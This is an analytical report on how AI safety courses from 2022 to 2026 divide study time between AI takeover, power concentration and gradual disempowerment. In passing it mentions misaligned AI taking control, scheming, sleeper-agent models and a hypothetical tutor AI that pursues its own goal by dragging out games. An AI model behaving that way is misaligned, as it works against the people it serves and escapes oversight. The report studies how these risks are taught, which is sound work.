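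The power concentration option had less new material than its title suggests. BlueDot Impact's *Option 1* lists only two texts, and all participants had just encountered one of them earlier in the course. That text is a report far too long to read in 50 minutes, so BlueDot may have assigned different parts of it each time. The other text summarises *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 with two endings. In one, misaligned AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, a small committee ends up controlling the most powerful AI. Some of the option's time therefore went to AI takeover rather than power concentration.

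The gradual disempowerment option, BlueDot Impact's *Option 2*, was fuller, with 70 minutes for the three core texts and 15 for exercises. Kulveit et al.'s paper and Christiano's *What failure looks like* were only optional.

Two of the three core texts came from BlueDot or its former specialist. Their inclusion is therefore weak evidence of how the wider field rated them, though this doesn't mean they were poor choices. The selection may also have affected what participants learned. Drago and Laine write mainly about the economy and the state, and *AI and Leviathan*, by the economist Samuel Hammond, is also about the state. Most participants learned about Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture, and their doubts about whether institutions could rescue each other, only to the extent that BlueDot's summary covered them.

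BlueDot also left out much of what the AI Safety Atlas counts as systemic risk. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* warns applicants that the course doesn't cover biased hiring software, measures of fairness or the full range of AI's present effects on society. The threats in Unit 3 were all potential catastrophes.

### The two topics' share of study time

BlueDot's course menu gives minutes for each part of a unit. A copy beside BlueDot Impact's *Make a plan* dates from March 2026, and another beside BlueDot Impact's *What future do you want?* from April. Both have the same figures for Unit 3:

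55 + 35 + 50 + 85 + 45 + 85 = 355 minutes

Power concentration and gradual disempowerment together take up 135 of these minutes, or 38%. The other four units have 130, 175, 135 and 165 minutes, excluding two hours of optional advice in Unit 5. That brings the whole course to 960 minutes, and the two topics take up 14% of it.

Few participants are likely to have done all of that. BlueDot Impact tells applicants to expect three hours of reading and writing for each unit, and every unit except the third fits within that time. Unit 3 takes between 135 and 175 minutes with one option, but at least 185 with two. BlueDot's course pages don't include a rule on how many options to complete, but these times strongly suggest that participants were meant to choose one.

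| Option taken | Unit 3 total | Course total | Minutes on the two topics | Share of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | 140 | 745 | 50 | 7% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 175 | 780 | 85 | 11% |
| Pandemics | 135 | 740 | 0 | 0% |
| Infrastructure collapse | 175 | 780 | 0 | 0% |
| All four | 355 | 960 | 135 | 14% |

The table counts only the options. If the five shared readings were equally long, every participant also spent 11 minutes on the coup report, which adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points to each row. Unit 5 is about participants' own plans, so including it lowers all the shares. Without it, the power concentration option makes up 9% of the course and the gradual disempowerment option 14%.

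Participants who chose gradual disempowerment in 2026 spent at least five times as large a share of the course on it as participants in 2022 spent on Part I of Christiano's post. Those who chose pandemics may have spent less time on gradual disempowerment than the 2022 participants spent on Part I.

Everyone studied competition between developers earlier, in a part of Unit 1 called *Steering the race to AGI*, which assigns 45 minutes to three texts. One criticises plans for AI safety that depend on tight central control, another argues that commercial pressure makes it practically impossible to run a large AI company ethically, and the third is about rivalry between states. Together they cover the incentives through which competition erodes oversight. Counting these texts, structural topics and power concentration make up 17% of the course for someone who took the gradual disempowerment option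 and 6% for someone who took pandemics. Both figures again exclude the shared coup reading.

BlueDot taught this competition as background to AI development, two units before the threats. Participants could see it as a cause of several kinds of harm, as in the Atlas. A reader who saw only the headings of Unit 3 would conclude that BlueDot had left it out.

### Takeover without an option of its own

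None of the four options was about misaligned AI taking control, but participants encountered that threat in several other places.

Karnofsky's essay and the summary of *AI 2027* were two of them. The most important was in Unit 4. BlueDot Impact's *Layer 2* assigns an introduction to alignment, an introduction to AI control (ways of using an AI system safely even if it might be working against its users) and a guide to protecting models from theft. The three readings take 40 minutes. If they are equally long, the alignment and control readings take about 27 minutes, and adding Karnofsky's essay brings the reading time on takeover and its remedies to nearly 40 minutes.

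Every participant was expected to do this reading. The required reading on coups took about 11 minutes, and there was none on gradual disempowerment, apart from anything in the general surveys. Takeover therefore still had the largest share of required reading among the three, while the newer topics had more reading time available to participants who chose them.

BlueDot could reasonably leave takeover out of the options because it already had a technical course on the subject. Participants with an hour and a half to spare would get more from a topic they couldn't study elsewhere. But the 35-minute exercise on priorities came before the options, so participants had to rank the threats after reading one essay on takeover and perhaps nothing substantial on gradual disempowerment.

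BlueDot wants people to finish the course with a view on "which threats matter", so the threats competed for participants' effort, but one forecast being right would not make another wrong. The same person could accept both Karnofsky's argument and Forethought's, and still decide to work on pandemics because of a background in biology.

### Defences against the new threats

Of the five planned layers, only "prevent", "constrain" and "withstand" had their own parts in Unit 4. The "detect" and "adapt and thrive" layers did not. Texts on testing models and looking inside them, which belonged to the planned "detect" layer, became optional reading under "constrain".

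Some of its material remained as optional reading under "withstand". BlueDot Impact's *Layer 3* has two optional texts on how society could adapt to advanced AI, and it again lists *The Intelligence Curse* as optional. The only core text is *d/acc: one year later* by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without putting a central authority in charge. This is a serious answer to the fear of concentrated power, but it does much less for people whose work is no longer needed.

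Someone who had just spent 85 minutes on gradual disempowerment would therefore find no core reading on taxation, ownership or democratic reform in the next unit. This partly reflects the state of the research, but Kulveit and colleagues propose some remedies, as do Drago and Laine, so the course could have included a short reading on them.

The material on prevention may have conflicted with the lesson on coups. BlueDot Impact's *Layer 1* assigns an open letter calling for an international AI treaty and a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The chapter predicts that the US government will take over the race to superintelligence in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Forethought says this kind of centralisation makes coups easier. A good facilitator could use this conflict to start a good discussion, and participants could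 draw on the Unit 1 text on central control, though those who had skipped the power concentration option would have had less to say.

BlueDot's practical method also suited some threats better than others. In autumn 2025 it brought seven participants to London for an in-person version of the course, which turned into an incubator for new organisations. The participants used kill-chain analysis, a military idea that security specialists have adopted. The analyst lists each step an attacker must complete and looks for the one that is easiest to block. To start a pandemic, for instance, a terrorist needs a design, the DNA, a laboratory and a way to spread the pathogen, so a company that screens DNA orders can stop the attack.

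A coup that relies on secret loyalties can be broken down in the same way. Gradual disempowerment has no attacker, and if one company were stopped, its competitors could carry on. The week's six project documents included plans for datacentre security, hidden guardrails for models and crisis simulations. Two people who came wanting to sell AI agents left with a plan to stop sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until something triggers them. These projects suit a founder with a small team, but creating a new tax system does not.

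One startup from that week, Exona, is relevant to competition because it prices the risk of AI models. BlueDot gave it £50,000. If such prices made poorly supervised systems more expensive to run, they would work like the fine in the game with two insurance companies.

### The technical, introductory and governance courses

Technical AI Safety, the other course BlueDot launched that autumn, had much less on the two topics. In Unit 5, BlueDot Impact's *Building defences* puts the coup report, the summary of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Saunter's overview of pandemics and a text on infrastructure collapse in one 50-minute block. If the four took equal time, coups and gradual disempowerment had 25 minutes between them. The course takes 30 hours over six units, each with a two-hour meeting, which leaves about 18 hours for preparation. The two topics took up a little over 2% of that preparation time.

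BlueDot Impact's first unit, *Building AI safely is hard*, also gave structural risk some time. Most of its 110 minutes of core reading covered misalignment: what alignment means, why it could be hard with current methods, and how models exploit badly specified goals. But the reading also included *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on how AI systems might fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. If the report took an average share of the unit's reading time, it would add 18 minutes and bring the total for structural risk and power concentration to about 4%.

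Those harms can arise between systems that each do what their owners want, so engineers on the course did encounter the idea that aligning one system at a time might not be enough. Christiano's post, Karnofsky's essay and its sequel on why AI would aim to defeat humanity were optional readings in the same unit. BlueDot recommends taking AGI Strategy first, so some participants would already have read about coups in more depth.

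In early 2025, just before the redesign, BlueDot Impact's *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* offered 20 places on an introductory programme of three hours a day. According to *Intro to Transformative AI* (2025), the first three units covered how AI systems work, what people are building and why, and the benefits AI could bring, and the fourth covered risks.

BlueDot Impact's *The Risks of AI* assigns 80 minutes to four core texts, including Jones's 2024 article and Christiano's 2019 post, which BlueDot had made optional in its alignment course the year before. By Ngo's old estimate of 20 minutes, Christiano's post takes up a quarter of that time. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* were both optional. *The Intelligence Curse* came out in April 2025, so BlueDot was adding new texts to its lists within months of publication, but it still relied on Christiano's post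 to explain slow loss of control.

| Course | *What failure looks like* | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Coup report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intro to Transformative AI, 2025 | Core | Optional | Not in the risk unit |
| AGI Strategy, early 2026 | Optional, within one option | Summary core within one option; paper optional | Core for everyone, and again within one option |
| Technical AI Safety | Optional | Summary core | Core |

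Of the three texts, only the coup report was core reading for everyone in both later courses. Once Christiano's post became optional, participants could study gradual disempowerment without learning that the post, the idea's best-known forerunner, treated it largely as a stage on the way to takeover.

BlueDot's governance course seems to assume that participants have already read the coup report. In a version from late 2026, the unit *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* lists it as optional, with the note "If you have not yet read this, read it!" The unit also has 3 hours 40 minutes of core reading on faster AI research, deterrence between states and whether control is the right goal. According to a note on one core text, participants may by now want to centralise everything, but doing so is also "how you get lock-in, capture, and abuse". Participants had to state their own position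 on this trade-off, over which BlueDot's interviewees had disagreed.

### What participants took away

Few participants have published accounts of the course, and those who have are unusual. BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy and looks for people already taking action on AI. By autumn 2025, it had received more than 2,000 applications to its two new courses. A handful of blog posts can't establish what most participants remembered, though they can show what some found valuable.

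Two participants' accounts of the technical course focus mainly on technical work. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer describes how the unit on looking inside neural networks changed what he was working on. He lists harm minimisation among the units but mentions neither coups nor gradual disempowerment. *Technical AI Safety* (2025), another participant's summary, covers safer training, evaluations and deceptive models. The course gave coups and gradual disempowerment 25 minutes, so this focus is roughly what one would expect.

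AGI Strategy had a different effect on Jason Collins, who had previously written in favour of handing more decisions to AI. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) says the weekly discussions sent him "down the rabbit hole" of the subject. He found many AI threats compelling but thought his background could contribute most to this one. Since the meetings caught his interest, his account also shows that the minutes on a reading list may be a poor measure of a course's effect.

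Collins saw a tension with his earlier views. Research going back to Paul Meehl's 1954 work has found that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some fields, and Collins still wants people to have those benefits. But he can imagine companies and states competing until humans have no part in decisions. He thinks this would increase the risks from misaligned AI and from people who misuse AI, so he sees gradual disempowerment as another reason to worry about takeover.

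Collins's list also fills a gap in BlueDot's readings, which argue mostly from economics and history, by adding decades of research on people who supervise machines. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if a machine does the routine work and leaves only the exceptions to a human operator, the operator gets less practice for handling them. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants with an imperfect decision aid did worse than participants with none. Both studies give reason to doubt that a human who stays in the loop will notice when something is wrong, though neither shows that a society could lose control of its future.

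## University and laboratory courses, 2024 to 2026

Courses outside BlueDot also covered the new topics, but most gave them less attention. Among courses at seven North American universities, only Princeton's had a session with "Concentration of Power" in its title, and most of that session's readings were about competition law and liability. MIT's student group names gradual disempowerment and power concentration in its overview of threats but has no core text devoted to either. Google DeepMind's short course for newcomers deals almost entirely with misaligned AI.

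### MIT's reading group

The MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) course spends the fourth of its eight weeks on threat models. In *Week 4*, the 2026 organisers present gradual disempowerment and power concentration as structural risks, after bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. The learning objectives, however, are about misaligned AI. Participants should be able to explain the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very capable system can have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that many goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The only other objective is to connect the alignment failures of the previous two weeks to large-scale harm, so participants could meet all the objectives without considering who would control an obedient AI.

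Two of the five core texts explain these two ideas, and a third is a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction. The fourth, the Center for AI Safety's overview, covers AI races and concentrated power. The fifth is a video about the *AI 2027* scenario, so participants may also encounter a small group in control of AI there.

The specialised texts rank below the core readings. Of the seven recommended readings, only Kulveit and colleagues' paper is specifically about people losing power without a takeover. The twelve further readings include the coup report, a paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh on risks that accumulate, and three texts on democracy and surveillance. The ranking matters more at MIT than it would elsewhere because MAIA sets no work outside the meetings, so participants read anything below the core list in their own time or not at all.

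MAIA's shorter descriptions of the course leave out more of the new material. Its spring 2026 outline includes gradual disempowerment among five topics for Week 4, but not power concentration. For the summer round, MAIA updated the outline of the week on interpretability and evaluations but did not change the line on threat models. MIT AI Alignment's recruitment text for autumn 2026, *Get Involved* (2026), summarises the same week as "Threat models for how misalignment could cause harm". The organisers evidently still see misalignment as the main topic and the newer topics as additions.

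In an earlier edition of the course, probably in autumn 2022, the MIT and Harvard student groups used their own adaptation of Ngo's alignment curriculum. According to *AGISF adaptation for in person groups*, they held eight two-hour meetings and did all the reading during them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* was a core text in Ngo's version at the time. If the groups kept it, MIT students read an original account of gradual loss of control as part of the course. In 2026 the post is not in any of Week 4's three tiers, and the paper that superseded it is optional. MIT students now hear the term "gradual disempowerment", but they may read less about how it would happen than students did in 2022.

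The format also makes it hard to add material, because all the reading happens inside a two-hour meeting and a new core text has to replace an old one or shorten the discussion. The MIT and Harvard organisers advised facilitators on which readings to cut. Around 40% of participants dropped out of that early round, so a topic near the end of such a course may reach far fewer people than one in the first week. MAIA's governance week is the seventh, and its outline covers tort law, control of computing power, export controls on China and a survey of regulators' tools.

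*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a student syllabus that names no university, lists Christiano's second failure story as a core text, with 15 minutes for reading and 15 for discussion. Ngo had offered it only as further reading. The syllabus places the story in the week on training AI towards the wrong goal. It takes up less than 3% of the 575 minutes of reading for core texts with a stated time. Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor the coup report is on the syllabus. One week includes a controversy over an unauthorised experiment on Reddit users that became public in late April 2025, so the compilers were still adding material after both texts had come out.

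### Student programmes at Harvard, Brown and USC

Harvard's student group, AISST, divides the subject between two courses. AISST tells applicants to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* (2026) that the course doesn't cover the governance implications of alignment problems. Anyone interested in those can take the policy fellowship instead, or do both.

The policy fellowship assigned reading on structural risk to all participants. The second week of its summer 2025 draft syllabus (AISST, 2025) included parts of an international scientific report on AI safety, with six pages on labour markets, unequal access to AI and market concentration, and three on loss of control. It is the only student programme covered here whose main readings include a single text with more assigned pages on economic risks than on loss of control. However, the concentration discussed in those pages is commercial,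 which is very different from the seizure of political power in a coup.

The same week, AISST assigned a ten-minute excerpt from the Center for AI Safety's overview, the text from which MIT's students could learn about races and concentrated power. AISST's excerpt was only pages 38 to 40, from the chapter on rogue AIs. Listing a general survey is therefore weak evidence that participants read about every danger it covers. Another core text that week was a 20-minute essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard.

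Brown's autumn 2024 technical programme ran for eight weeks, with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion each week. The Brown AI Safety Team promised an overview of alignment, "the catastrophic risks posed by advanced misaligned AI", and research that might reduce them. The programme predated the 2025 papers and was almost identical to the older course that BlueDot and Ngo had taught.

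A year later the group ran a policy programme with eight sessions, including an opening one on foundations. The session titles in Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2025) include an overview of risks, safety standards, compute governance and approaches to regulation, but none is about concentrated power or how societies might adapt. The second and third sessions have the same titles as the second and third weeks at Harvard. One group probably copied the other, or both adapted an older syllabus, so the shared titles don't represent two independent judgements about what matters.

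AI Safety USC, the University of Southern California's group, covers alignment and governance in a single curriculum. It prefers short readings, meets in groups of five to ten, and wants participants to form their own views on the risks rather than defer to others. The undated course description defines governance broadly, as how society can manage the transition to a world with AI. It doesn't mention structural risk or coups, though structural risk would fit that definition well.

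### Courses for credit

Roger Grosse explained why his winter 2024 alignment course at Toronto left out structural risk. His introduction on the course site (University of Toronto, 2024) names centralisation, widespread unemployment and military arms races, and calls such problems pressing and worthy of serious research. But he treats them as separate from his subject because they follow directly from what people design AI to do. He focuses on the problems that more general and autonomous systems would add, such as abilities nobody thought to check for and goals that a system pursues without supervision. The first half of the course used idealised models, such as a perfect planner, to reason about AI that didn't exist yet, and the second half covered practical methods for language models.

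Grosse's distinction is a sensible way to limit a course to a single problem. It also excludes gradual disempowerment by definition, since in that scenario each company's AI does the job its owner bought it for. His students would have learned that such dangers exist and that other people study them. He had few earlier courses to draw on. By his count, major universities had offered only four regular courses on alignment before his, three of them in the previous six months.

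Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto for 2026–27, still leans towards misaligned agents. It spends a week on agency and decision theory, including instrumental goals, power-seeking and corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off). The suggested readings include Hendrycks's textbook, which covers the mathematics of competition.

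Two of the twelve sessions in Peter Henderson's spring 2025 seminar at Princeton University, *COS 598A* (2025), covered governance. One was on "Concentration of Power, Liability, and Regulation" and the other was on economic impacts. Another session covered multi-agent systems, and its suggested readings included *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the report that BlueDot assigned to its technical participants.

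Most of the eight suggestions for the session on concentrated power are about law. Three concern monopoly or antitrust, including Lina Khan's article on Amazon. Two are about tort law, under which people can sue for harm, and one is about employment law after automation. Only one, an economics article called *AI-tocracy*, is about autocratic government. The list understandably omits the coup report, which came out the same month as the session, but it also omits *Gradual Disempowerment*, which had been available since January.

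Competition law gives students an existing remedy for private power that applies even if nobody planned a catastrophe, though it would do little to restrain a president. BlueDot's unit on defences lacked such a remedy. Liability works less well for structural risk, because a court needs a defendant whose conduct caused the harm.

Princeton students may not have discussed concentrated power much even in that session. From the second week on, two panels were to debate one or two papers each, with a presenter, two critics and two defenders. The audience scored each paper before and after the debate. Panels could choose from the suggested papers or propose their own. If both panels chose papers on tort law, only the opening lecture could have covered concentrated power.

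Stanford's CS120 gave governance slightly less time in 2025 than in 2024. In autumn 2024, technical AI governance had a full guest session (Stanford, 2024). A year later, governance shared a session with evaluation, while AI and mental health got a session of its own (Stanford, 2025). None of the 18 class meetings in 2025 has gradual disempowerment or concentrated power in its title. The course doesn't focus on takeover either. The meeting closest to that topic, "What Is Intelligence and Does It Want?", became optional in 2025, and most of the others cover the reliability, testing and training of existing systems.

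### Harvard's lecture course

Boaz Barak's autumn 2025 course at Harvard, *CS 2881R*, covered a wider range of threats. Its schedule lists 13 lectures of up to 2 hours 45 minutes. One is about economic effects, including inequality and the replacement of labour, and another is about autonomous weapons, escalation and mass surveillance. A third covers scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims.

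Barak told students in the first lecture that the course would try not to be too opinionated about which risks mattered most. He then listed failure modes, roughly ordered from classic ones to those that sound like science fiction. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, the notes by Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, puts ordinary security failures first and scheming last. Gradual disempowerment is sixth of nine, alongside job losses and emotional attachment, and concentration of power is seventh, with surveillance and arms races. Barak therefore treated both as closer to familiar problems than a scheming AI, while a course built around takeover would introduce them the other way around.

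The readings for that lecture included a serious argument against a rapid loss of control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider AI a normal technology, like electricity. They argue that it will spread slowly through areas where mistakes are dangerous, and that regulation and market incentives will help people remain in charge. Slow adoption would give people longer to respond, but as Chooi and colleagues noted, savings in cost and time could still push organisations to give AI more consequential work. This incentive is the core of the argument that competition erodes oversight.

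Students also discussed *AI 2027*. Wang answered the objection that companies adopt new technology too slowly for its timeline by arguing that most of the danger in the scenario comes from competition and the use of new systems inside AI companies. Neither requires the wider public to adopt each new system. A student could therefore learn about structural causes from a story mostly about takeover.

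In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak's picture of a good outcome does not account for concentrated power. He plots possible futures by economic growth and life expectancy, wants the world to end up high on both, and says the course will focus on technical ways to get there. OpenAI's o3 model supplied the numbers, which he calls illustrative.

| Scenario for the next decade | Total economic growth | Change in life expectancy |
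|---|---|---|
| AI utopia | +55% | +8 years |
| Technofeudal oligarchy | +79% | +5 years |
| Digital authoritarianism | +48% | +3.5 years |
| AI stagnation | +20% | +1 year |
| Takeover by a power-seeking AI | −30% | −30 years |

The oligarchy has the fastest growth in the table, although a tiny elite owns the wealth and everyone else lives under tight control with few civil liberties. The details are arbitrary, but the two measures would also miss the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to occur while living standards rise, at least for a while. To warn students about that, a teacher would need a third measure, such as how far people can still change their government.

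The schedule does not list the coup report either. It does include two preparatory readings by Tom Davidson on how fast AI could improve itself, one written with Rose Hadshar, who also worked on the coup report. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, was the guest for the economics lecture. Barak also works at OpenAI and told students about the potential conflict of interest. These ties to OpenAI are a good reason to invite an outsider when the subject is how much power AI companies should have, though they don't discredit the lecture.

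Teachers may also cover what the people they know can teach. Nicholas Carlini, who researches ways to attack AI models, was on the 2025 guest lists at Princeton, Harvard and Stanford. None of the three schedules lists a guest lecture on gradual disempowerment or coups.

### The courses compared

| Course | Date | Sessions | Structural risk and gradual disempowerment | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
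| Toronto, alignment | Winter 2024 | Weekly for one term | Introduction only, as outside the course's subject | Same |
| Brown, technical | Autumn 2024 | 8 | Not in the course aims | Not in the course aims |
| Princeton, COS 598A | Spring 2025 | 12 | Sessions on multi-agent systems and economic impacts; students choose the readings | One shared session; students choose the readings |
| Student syllabus, no university named | Spring 2025 | 8 | Christiano's second failure story, core | None |
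| Harvard, AISST policy | Summer 2025 | 8 | Labour markets, core | Market concentration, core |
| Harvard, CS 2881R | Autumn 2025 | 13 | First lecture; lecture on economic effects | First lecture; part of the lecture on military uses and surveillance |
| Stanford, CS120 | Autumn 2025 | 18 | No session | No session |
| Brown, policy | Autumn 2025 | 8 | No session of its own | No session of its own |
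| MIT, MAIA | 2026 | 8 | Week 4 overview; Kulveit and colleagues recommended | Week 4 overview; part of a core survey; coup report further reading |
| USC, introductory | Undated | Weekly | Not in the course description | Not in the course description |

Harvard's lecture course and Stanford's course required attendance, so a lecture in either counts as core even if it had no assigned text. A topic's absence from the session titles is weaker evidence, because a lecturer may spend ten minutes on something that isn't on the schedule.

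These courses are a small convenience sample. They leave out universities outside North America and nearly all teaching in politics, law and philosophy departments, where concentrated power is an old subject and a lecturer might add AI to an existing course without calling it AI safety. They also leave out courses that focus more narrowly on takeover. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, for example, covers why a superintelligence might not share its operator's aims and what could be done about it. Choosing that course instead of CS120 to represent Stanford would give a very different impression of the university.

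### Google DeepMind's short course

Google DeepMind released a free course on AGI safety in early 2025, with short recorded talks and exercises that take about 75 minutes. Its account of extreme risk starts with an AI system that deliberately plans towards a misaligned goal and adopts useful subgoals. One viewer suggested the example of a chess tutor whose real goal is to play as many moves as possible. It might drag out games and teach just well enough to stop the pupil from quitting.

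The course then explains how such a goal could arise from a badly specified objective or through goal misgeneralisation. It spends 28 minutes on the alignment problem, 27 on the company's technical approach and 18 on governance. The governance material covers institutions, safety practices at leading AI companies and tests for dangerous abilities. No talk is devoted to structural risk or concentrated power.

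The company's April 2025 safety paper covers more, counting structural risks as a fourth area beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Shah and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues on gradual loss of control. Their other examples of structural risk include AI companions that displace real relationships, more durable dictatorships, and a world in which everyone asks the same assistant for moral advice. They say these problems may or may not be severe enough to count as significant harm to humanity.

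The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because it sorts risks by the kind of defence each one needs. A developer can counter misuse, where the user is the adversary, by restricting access and watching for abuse, and misalignment, where the AI is the adversary, by improving training and monitoring the system. Ordinary safety engineering should handle most mistakes. Structural risks have no adversary, each tends to need its own solution, and people may first have to agree politically on what a solution would be. The paper describes governance as at least as important as technical work, so its narrow scope reflects what a developer can do alone more than a judgement that the other risks are small.

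Shah and colleagues are less convincing when they define structural risks as having causes that work slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to respond. They also think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development until people have very little time to notice problems, in which case a structural risk might not be slow.

Coups fit awkwardly into the four areas. If a president used a company's AI to seize power against the company's wishes, that would be misuse. If the developer's own chief executive plotted the coup, it would count as neither misuse nor misalignment, and it wouldn't be structural because someone planned it. Shah and colleagues expect better alignment techniques to help with structural risks too, for instance by letting regulators require models to follow loosely worded rules. The same techniques would also help a chief executive who wanted AI loyal only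 to him.

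## The 2026 revisions and whether these risks compete with takeover

BlueDot Impact dropped the four options in Unit 3 of its AGI Strategy course between mid-May and late September 2026. On 17 May, BlueDot's *Pathways to Harm* still offered gradual disempowerment as an option, with 70 minutes of core reading. By 27 September, the course outline listed three threats in the unit: loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Takeover, previously covered in scattered readings, now came under loss of control, and the power concentration heading was renamed authoritarianism. Gradual disempowerment and attacks on critical infrastructure no longer had their own headings.

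The headings no longer include the word "option", and the unit ends with a part called "Bring the arguments together", so participants probably study all three threats. They now compare the threats at the end of the unit, whereas in the spring version they ranked them before reading much about most of them.

The outline lists no readings or study times for these parts, and neither the outline nor the course page gives a reason for the change. BlueDot Impact still expects three hours of study per unit, according to the course page. If the five parts of Unit 3 are equally long, each takes 36 minutes, or 4% of the course's 15 hours. The part on authoritarianism would then be shorter than the old 50-minute option on power concentration, and the part on biological misuse shorter than the old 45-minute option on pandemics, but participants no longer have to choose between the two subjects.

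"Loss of control" can mean more than takeover. Jones's 2024 article for BlueDot used the phrase for both gradual and sudden routes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and emphasises conditions outside the model: where people deploy it, how it can affect the world, and what they authorise it to do. A company that widens its AI's permissions to keep up with a competitor would fit under that heading, although the pressure on the company is structural. Some of the material on gradual disempowerment may therefore have moved there. "Authoritarianism" is narrower than power concentration. It fits a company that becomes too rich to regulate less well than a president who seizes a state.

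Unit 1 still covers competition between developers, now under the heading "Competition and coordination problems". Unit 4 is no longer organised as layers of defence, and one of its new parts is about pacing, presumably how fast AI development should go.

BlueDot Impact's follow-on course, *Frontier AI Governance*, doesn't clearly fill the gap. Its fourth unit has power concentration in the title, but the unit's two texts on slow loss of control are optional. One is Christiano's 2019 post, and the other is an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. BlueDot recommends the article with the remark that it "features gradual disempowerment as well".

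### A beginner course about one threat

Lens Academy, a small nonprofit that was finishing a trial course with 20 students in early 2026, chose to teach a single threat, misaligned superintelligence, which it calls "the central risk". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Lens's staff think most introductions to AI safety cover many topics shallowly, so people finish them having heard the ideas but often can't explain why alignment is hard or think strategically about what to work on.

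Lens Academy's August 2026 post *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures* describes the group's AI Risk Fundamentals as a beginner course focused on takeover. The six-week course follows one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An earlier announcement, *Learn about the risks of superintelligence*, also promised material on governance and how society might respond, but its list of topics doesn't include concentrated power.

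Lens chose the book for practical reasons. While preparing its first course, the team found few texts that beginners could easily understand, and the best were often chapters of this book. In Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, the staff add that the book seems to persuade newcomers, though it has less effect on people already in the field. Their thin evidence comes from one trial book club and several people who mentioned the book when they applied for advice calls with another organisation. The staff hope the book will convince enough readers to bring about a global pause in the development of superintelligence, an aim that gives the course less reason to spend a week on other threats.

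*Reflections on Lens Academy* is by a participant who had expected a wide range of readings and worried that a single book would feel restrictive, but each discussion built on the previous chapters. After every reading, participants wrote down what they remembered, then which claims they doubted, and only then answered questions about the argument. The participant concluded that depth often matters more than breadth for newcomers. Lens's founder commented that the team would probably add some other resources, mainly on the AI safety field and possible next steps.

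The argument for depth doesn't favour takeover over any other subject, though. A teacher could spend six weeks on Kulveit and colleagues' paper and get the same benefits. Lens's choice also depends on the belief that takeover is the central risk, which people who accept the newer threat models may or may not share.

### Whether one forecast makes the other less likely

Academic work on slower catastrophes has mostly presented them as risks in addition to takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The decisive hypothesis is that a single abrupt, large-scale event causes it. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

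The smaller disruptions are familiar social harms such as misinformation, lost privacy, biased decisions and economic instability. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. She objects to treating these harms as separate from existential risk. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru because hers weren't "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh calls the decisive and accumulative routes complementary and wants governance to deal with both.

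The two routes can also combine, since an attempted takeover could be the final shock to a society that no longer trusts its institutions and so is worse at noticing or resisting it. But Kasirzadeh's distinction is about how a catastrophe unfolds, so it doesn't exactly match the threat models that courses teach. A coup by humans can be as abrupt as an AI takeover, and gradual disempowerment needs no final shock, since people could lose their influence without anything collapsing.

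Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is more explicit about how smaller harms could add up. His model has three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

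The second claim matters most to people who study one threat at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that disinformation alone would do 2 units of damage, unemployment 3 and cyberattacks 1, and that society could survive anything below 12. Three specialists adding up their estimates would get 6 and conclude that society was safe. But if unemployed people are easier to mislead, and a distrusted government can't organise repairs after an attack, the real total might be 15. Whether the harms would reinforce each other that strongly is an empirical question. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve attention, much as NASA studies ways a mission might fail without predicting that it will.

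Bales wants people to take power concentration and the disempowerment of humanity seriously "alongside worries about AI takeover". Yet his model rules out the best-known kind of takeover, at least for a while, by assuming that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with, and that no AI agents have insatiable goals. He adds that even if these conditions held only briefly, getting through that period well might be important. Interacting harms could then come first and affect how well people handle a later danger of takeover.

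Lens's main text leaves less room for other threats. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. If they are right, no dictator could rule for long through superintelligence, because it wouldn't stay obedient. A coup that relied on weaker AI would still be possible, as would a long decline before superintelligence arrived. The threats compete mainly once AI becomes very powerful, and how much they compete depends on how likely alignment is to fail at that stage. Someone who thinks the chance of failure is 95% has at most 5% left for a lasting dictatorship run with obedient superintelligence. If they put it at 20% instead, they have up to 80% left and much more reason to ask whom the AI will obey.

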